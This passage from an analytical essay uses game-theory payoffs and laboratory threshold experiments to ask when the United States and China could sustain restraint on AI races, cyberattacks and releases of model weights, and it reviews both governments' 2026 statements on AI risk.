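A state that holds back always gives up *g*. It avoids *c* only if its rival holds back too. If it puts the chance of that at *q*, restraint pays when *qc* is greater than *g*, or

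*q* > *g*/*c*

This formula follows from the payoffs in Abraham and colleagues' paper, though they do not give it themselves. With the same numbers as before (*A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3), *g* is 1.6.

| Shared cost, *c* | Confidence a state needs in its rival |
|---|---|
| 1 | No level is enough |
| 2 | 80 per cent |
| 4 | 40 per cent |
| 16 | 10 per cent |

A government that expected a loss of 16, twice the difference between winning and losing, would hold back even if it thought its rival would probably cheat. If it expected a loss of 2, it would hold back only if it trusted its rival a good deal. If it expected a loss of 1, it would accelerate even if it was certain the rival would hold back.

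Confidence matters this much only because the model assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the shared cost. If each accelerating programme instead added its own cost of *c*, a state could avoid that cost by holding back, whatever its rival did. It would then race if *c* were 1 and hold back if *c* were 2, regardless of its confidence in the rival.

The formula also assumes that each state suffers all the damage from an accident. Abraham and colleagues mention that one country may be better than another at pushing the risks of AI onto others. If an accident would do 16 units of damage but a state expected to suffer only an eighth of it, it would need 80 per cent confidence instead of 10. If it expected to suffer a sixteenth, even certainty would not be enough.

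### Why smaller risks can be harder

Most smaller harms from AI fall unevenly across countries. For example, the victims of a scam that uses AI to imitate relatives' voices may all live outside the country that built the AI. Losing control of a superintelligence, however, would also harm the country that built it.

A smaller risk also justifies less spending on inspections. Suppose we divide all four payoffs in Gan's example by ten, so that mutual restraint is worth 0.25, breakout 0.32 and a mutual race 0.10. The gain from cheating and the possible loss shrink by the same factor, so inspectors still need about 0.032 findings a month to deter it. That still costs each government 0.86, but avoiding the race is now worth only 0.15. Neither government would pay for inspections unless their cost fell to about a sixth of that amount.

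The size of a breach also affects whether it is worth punishing. A government might end a whole agreement over a secret frontier training run, but it would hardly break off trade talks over one gang of hackers. Suppose the victim loses 0.3 by retaliating and 0.1 from each breach. It is better off ignoring a breach unless it expects retaliation to prevent at least three more breaches. A rival that keeps its breaches small and occasional may never give the victim enough reason to respond.

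Gan, citing the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, notes that rivals cooperate more easily when the shared stake is large and the players are few. A pause between the United States and China would have both advantages. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel and colleagues expect that a moratorium would become harder to sustain if more states could build superintelligence. Many more people can cause smaller harms. If each actor independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 90 per cent for two governments but only 8 per cent for 50 groups.

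### AI-enabled cyberattacks

Suppose two governments promise not to use AI to attack each other's companies. If one attacks anyway, it gains 0.3, perhaps from stolen designs, and the victim loses 1.

| Mutual restraint | Breakout | Mutual attacks | Lone restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1 |

Each government gains 0.3 by attacking, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the attacks were ten times as harmful, the agreement would be worth far more, but the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. The attacker would still gain 0.3 because all the extra damage would fall on the other side. In the RAND model, by contrast, raising *c* eventually turns the game into a stag hunt because the state that accelerates suffers too.

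The victim therefore has to punish the attacker itself. If it answers every attack it can trace with one of equal size, the attacker loses 1 for each traced attack, and will lose more than it gains on average once the victim can trace more than 30 per cent of attacks. If the victim dares to respond only half as hard, that threshold rises to 60 per cent. The victim also has to avoid blaming the wrong country, which is difficult when criminals and governments may use the same tools.

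A government might also have to spend money policing hackers who attack only foreigners, and the benefit would go to its rival. It might do so if the rival did the same, but neither could easily tell whether the other had tried and failed to catch its criminals or had not tried at all.

Some cyberattacks also harm the attacker. An AI program that spread by itself through software both countries use might shut down hospitals in both. An attacker that expected to lose more than 0.3 from its own attack would have no reason to launch it. Governments might therefore agree more easily to ban self-spreading attacks than to ban stealing designs, even though the first ban sounds more ambitious.

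### Releasing model weights

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards. Suppose a release benefits the company's country by 0.5 units, because foreign developers build on its technology, but also helps criminals do 4 units of damage, spread equally over 20 countries. The company's country suffers 0.2 units of that damage, so it gains 0.3 units overall.

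If the United States and China each release a model, each suffers 0.2 from its own release and 0.2 from the other's, but still has a net gain of 0.1. If neither released, both would get 0. The two countries therefore prefer releasing to an agreement not to release, even though each release does the world far more harm than good. The agreement fails the participation condition because most of the victims have no part in negotiating it.

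Now suppose the United States and China have more for criminals to steal, and each suffers 0.4 from every release. A country that releases alone gains 0.1, but if both release, each loses 0.3. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the temptation to release is weak, and market access worth slightly more than 0.1 would remove the temptation. Inspectors would have little to do, since everyone can see when a company publishes a model.

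No one can take back a model once it has been published. If ten companies could each publish a similar model, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one does not. Once one company publishes, the others give up the benefits of a release without preventing much harm by holding back. A government could still punish the first company to discourage the next, more dangerous release, but it would be too late to prevent this one.

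Publishing a model could also create a civilisation-scale risk. If the model gave anyone with enough chips most of what they needed to build superintelligence, the country it came from would be in as much danger as its rival. Its government would then have a selfish reason to stop its own companies from publishing such models, though it would still worry about companies in other countries.

### Why smaller risks can be easier

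Cyberattacks and releases recur, with no final round in which a government could win the contest and escape punishment. This gives governments a form of enforcement they may not have in a race to superintelligence. In the cyberattack example, a government that attacks first gains 0.3 once. If the victim then retaliates every year, the first government loses 0.7 a year compared with mutual restraint. It does better to comply if it gives next year at least 30 per cent as much weight as this one.

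Most small breaches also give a cheating government no lasting advantage, so inspectors have more time to find them. When the payoffs in Gan's game are a tenth as large, both governments would pay for inspections at the original price if a breakout took 69 months to succeed instead of 12.

Governments can learn from smaller incidents. After a hundred cyberattacks, they have some idea of how often attacks happen, what they cost and which defences work, and they can then correct a bad agreement. Nobody can estimate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence in this way, because it has never happened, and a government might not survive the first case.

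The confidence a state needs in its rival depends heavily on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose two governments agree that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 160, which is 20 times the difference between winning and losing in the RAND example. If one puts the probability at 10 per cent, its expected loss is 16 and it needs 10 per cent confidence in its rival. If the other puts it at 2 per cent, its expected loss is 3.2 and it needs 50 per cent confidence. A government that put the probability below 1 per cent would race however much it trusted its rival. Reasonable people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by more than this.

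The prize may also grow with the danger, and restraint becomes easier only if the danger grows faster. An AI system powerful enough to ruin both countries would probably be worth more to the country that controlled it than a system that could only commit fraud. If the difference between winning and losing rose from 8 to 80, *g* would rise from 1.6 to 16, and at a shared cost of 16 a state would need complete confidence in its rival. Abraham and colleagues treat the cost and the prize as independent, but acknowledge that a link between them could change what states do.

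Small accidents could even help with the larger problem. Abraham and colleagues suggest that accelerated development might cause minor accidents, and that public anger might then slow the country responsible. If this halved the advantage of accelerating, *g* would fall to 0.8. At a shared cost of 2, a state would need 40 per cent confidence instead of 80.

Modest agreements also require only modest concessions. A government that promises to report cyber incidents does not have to worry that it has given its rival long-term dominance. But, as Downs and colleagues warn, keeping easy promises is weak evidence that the two sides could keep hard ones.

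### Experiments with a catastrophic threshold

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether a shared catastrophe makes people cooperate. Barrett set out the theory in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, arguing that if avoiding a dangerous threshold is worth enough to every country, "nature herself enforces an agreement". A country that did less than its share would push everyone, itself included, past the threshold, so countries need only coordinate.

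Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, every member lost a large sum, €15 in the basic version. Before buying chips, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

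| Chips needed | Loss if the group falls short | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe ruined the groups' chances of avoiding it, though uncertainty about how bad it would be did no harm. In the last two versions, a spinning wheel chose the threshold after the students had paid. Sixteen of the 20 groups bought so few chips that they were certain to fall short, and the other four still had at least an 80 per cent chance of falling short.

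If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the other nine students give 15 each, the tenth can save €5.25 by giving nothing, after allowing for the €0.05 that each chip pays back, but will then lose €15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the group's total is already in that range, one more expensive chip costs €1 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets €0.05 back. The ten students together would gain €2 from the chip, but no single student has reason to buy it, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

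Uncertainty about the threshold also made pledges a poorer guide to what students would give. When the threshold was known and the loss was fixed, 98 per cent of students gave at least what they had pledged, and in each of the two groups that failed, one person gave far less. When only the threshold was uncertain, students proposed higher targets and pledged nearly 16 chips each, but gave fewer than eight. Many used their pledges to encourage others to give.

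In a second paper, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, asked how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Their theory puts the limit at

loss ÷ (price of an expensive chip − what it pays back to the buyer) = 15/0.95 = 15.8 chips

Groups should succeed if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than that and fail if it is wider. The paper reports on 500 students, with ten groups for each range.

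| Range of possible thresholds | Width | Result | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 0 | 8 groups avoided catastrophe | 98 per cent |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 groups were certain to avoid it and the other 6 had at least a 30 per cent chance | 80 per cent |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | No group avoided it | 55 per cent |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | No group avoided it | 46 per cent |
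| 100 to 200 | 100 | 1 group reduced the risk, to 93 per cent | 18 per cent |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they may come from the same groups. The new evidence is in the middle rows, where cooperation collapsed between widths of 10 and 20, about where the theory predicted.

For AI, this suggests that the United States and China would have to agree on roughly where the danger starts, but not on how terrible a loss of control would be. Nobody knows which training run or level of capability would cross that threshold. MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations is a cautious choice, and a government could always argue that the real threshold is a little higher. Climate negotiators have the same difficulty. The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and ideally to 1.5°C, and Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals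 of shifting climate tipping points*, take the two figures as a sign of deep uncertainty about the threshold.

A civilisation-scale loss might make up for this. The limit in Barrett and Dannenberg's formula rises with the size of the loss, so if each student had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, groups should have been able to cooperate even with a range of 100 to 200. No one has tested that, but the formula does mean that the experiments are weaker evidence against an agreement to prevent extinction than they may first appear, provided governments believe they are risking extinction.

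The students could gain nothing by crossing the threshold first, so they had less reason to defect than a government that expects superintelligence to make it dominant. On the other hand, the ten students played only once, while two governments can monitor and respond to each other for years, which should make cooperation easier. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews later experiments, concludes that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

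### When a race is too dangerous to threaten

In Gan's model, an agreement is not most secure when AI is most dangerous, because a threat to resume racing deters nobody if the race is too dangerous to join. The formula *g*/*c* leaves this out, because states in the RAND model always prefer to answer a breakout by racing.

In Gan's main example, a mutual race has a 40 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan also runs the game with the risks from the simulation behind the paper, where the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if one country develops at full speed and 80 per cent if both race from the start of the pause.

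If inspectors catch the follower in the first month, the leader can resume its own programme or wait. Resuming gives it a 20 per cent chance of surviving with half of strategic control, at a development cost of 0.8, so it is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2. Waiting loses the race but saves most of the cost, and is worth at least 0 even if the follower's programme alone is as dangerous as two programmes would be. The leader therefore waits, so inspections cannot deter the follower.

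Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. After 6.1 months, the leader would rather race than lose, so its threat to race becomes credible. By month 10.4, however, the follower has accumulated so many chips that deterring it costs more than the governments will pay. The threat can therefore support an agreement for only a little over four months, and something else would have to keep the two governments in the pause for the first six.

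Lower risk creates the opposite problem. If full-speed development has a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a race carries a 28 per cent risk and the leader's threat is credible from the first day. But the pause then prevents much less harm, and the governments will not continue it beyond month 0.1, or about three days. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would last until month 5.3. Lower risk also makes cheating relatively more attractive, because in Gan's payoffs each percentage point of risk removed is worth 0.05 to a government with sole strategic control but only 0.03 to one that shares it.

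| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Risk in a mutual race | When an agreement is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| 75 per cent | 80 per cent | Month 6.1 to month 10.4 |
| 25 per cent | 28 per cent | Start to month 0.1 |

The main example, in which support lasts 18.9 months, does better than either. Gan chose its risks by hand instead of taking them from the simulation, so this result does not show that 40 per cent is an ideal level of danger.

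Governments that considered a race almost suicidal would need a penalty other than racing, such as an end to chip deliveries. They might need no threat at all if even a lone programme seemed dangerous enough. In the main example, breakout is worth less than mutual restraint once a lone programme has more than a 34 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so a follower that believed the risk was that high would not want to break out. The worst case for an agreement is when a race between two countries looks deadly but a lone programme looks fairly safe, because a country that cheats can then hope its rival will be too frightened to follow.

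### What governments say about the risk

All of this depends on what the American and Chinese governments believe about the risk. Both have at times acknowledged extreme risks. At Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, they were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. In September 2026, concern about such risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

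*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November that regulation could hamper innovation. A president who means this would put a low value on *c*, and no reassurance could persuade him to pause.

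The term "super intelligence" in the September agreement is little help in judging what he thinks. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). It therefore covers ordinary AI products as well as systems that might escape control.

Xi's call for AI to stay under human control sounds closer to a fear of catastrophe, but it could refer to weapons as easily as to a superintelligence that nobody can switch off. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Two governments could want that rule simply to avoid an accidental war.

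Chinese officials have also spoken of AI mainly as something to develop. When the foreign ministry confirmed in May that China and the United States would hold talks on AI, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance for the good of civilisation. The statement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), does not mention catastrophe or loss of control.

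Public statements may hide what officials think, because a government that admits to being frightened weakens its position in a negotiation. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was getting ahead, as Asia Times (2026) reported. An American or Chinese president who expected a catastrophe might therefore sound confident, but would then be hiding the belief that could persuade the other to hold back. In the RAND example, two governments that both privately put the shared cost at 16 need only 10 per cent confidence in each other. They will have less than that if each believes the other's public statements and concludes that the other will race whatever happens.

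Public opinion gives leaders some room to be more open. Roussel and colleagues cite 2025 polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A president who took that position could explain restraint to Beijing as what voters wanted rather than as fear.
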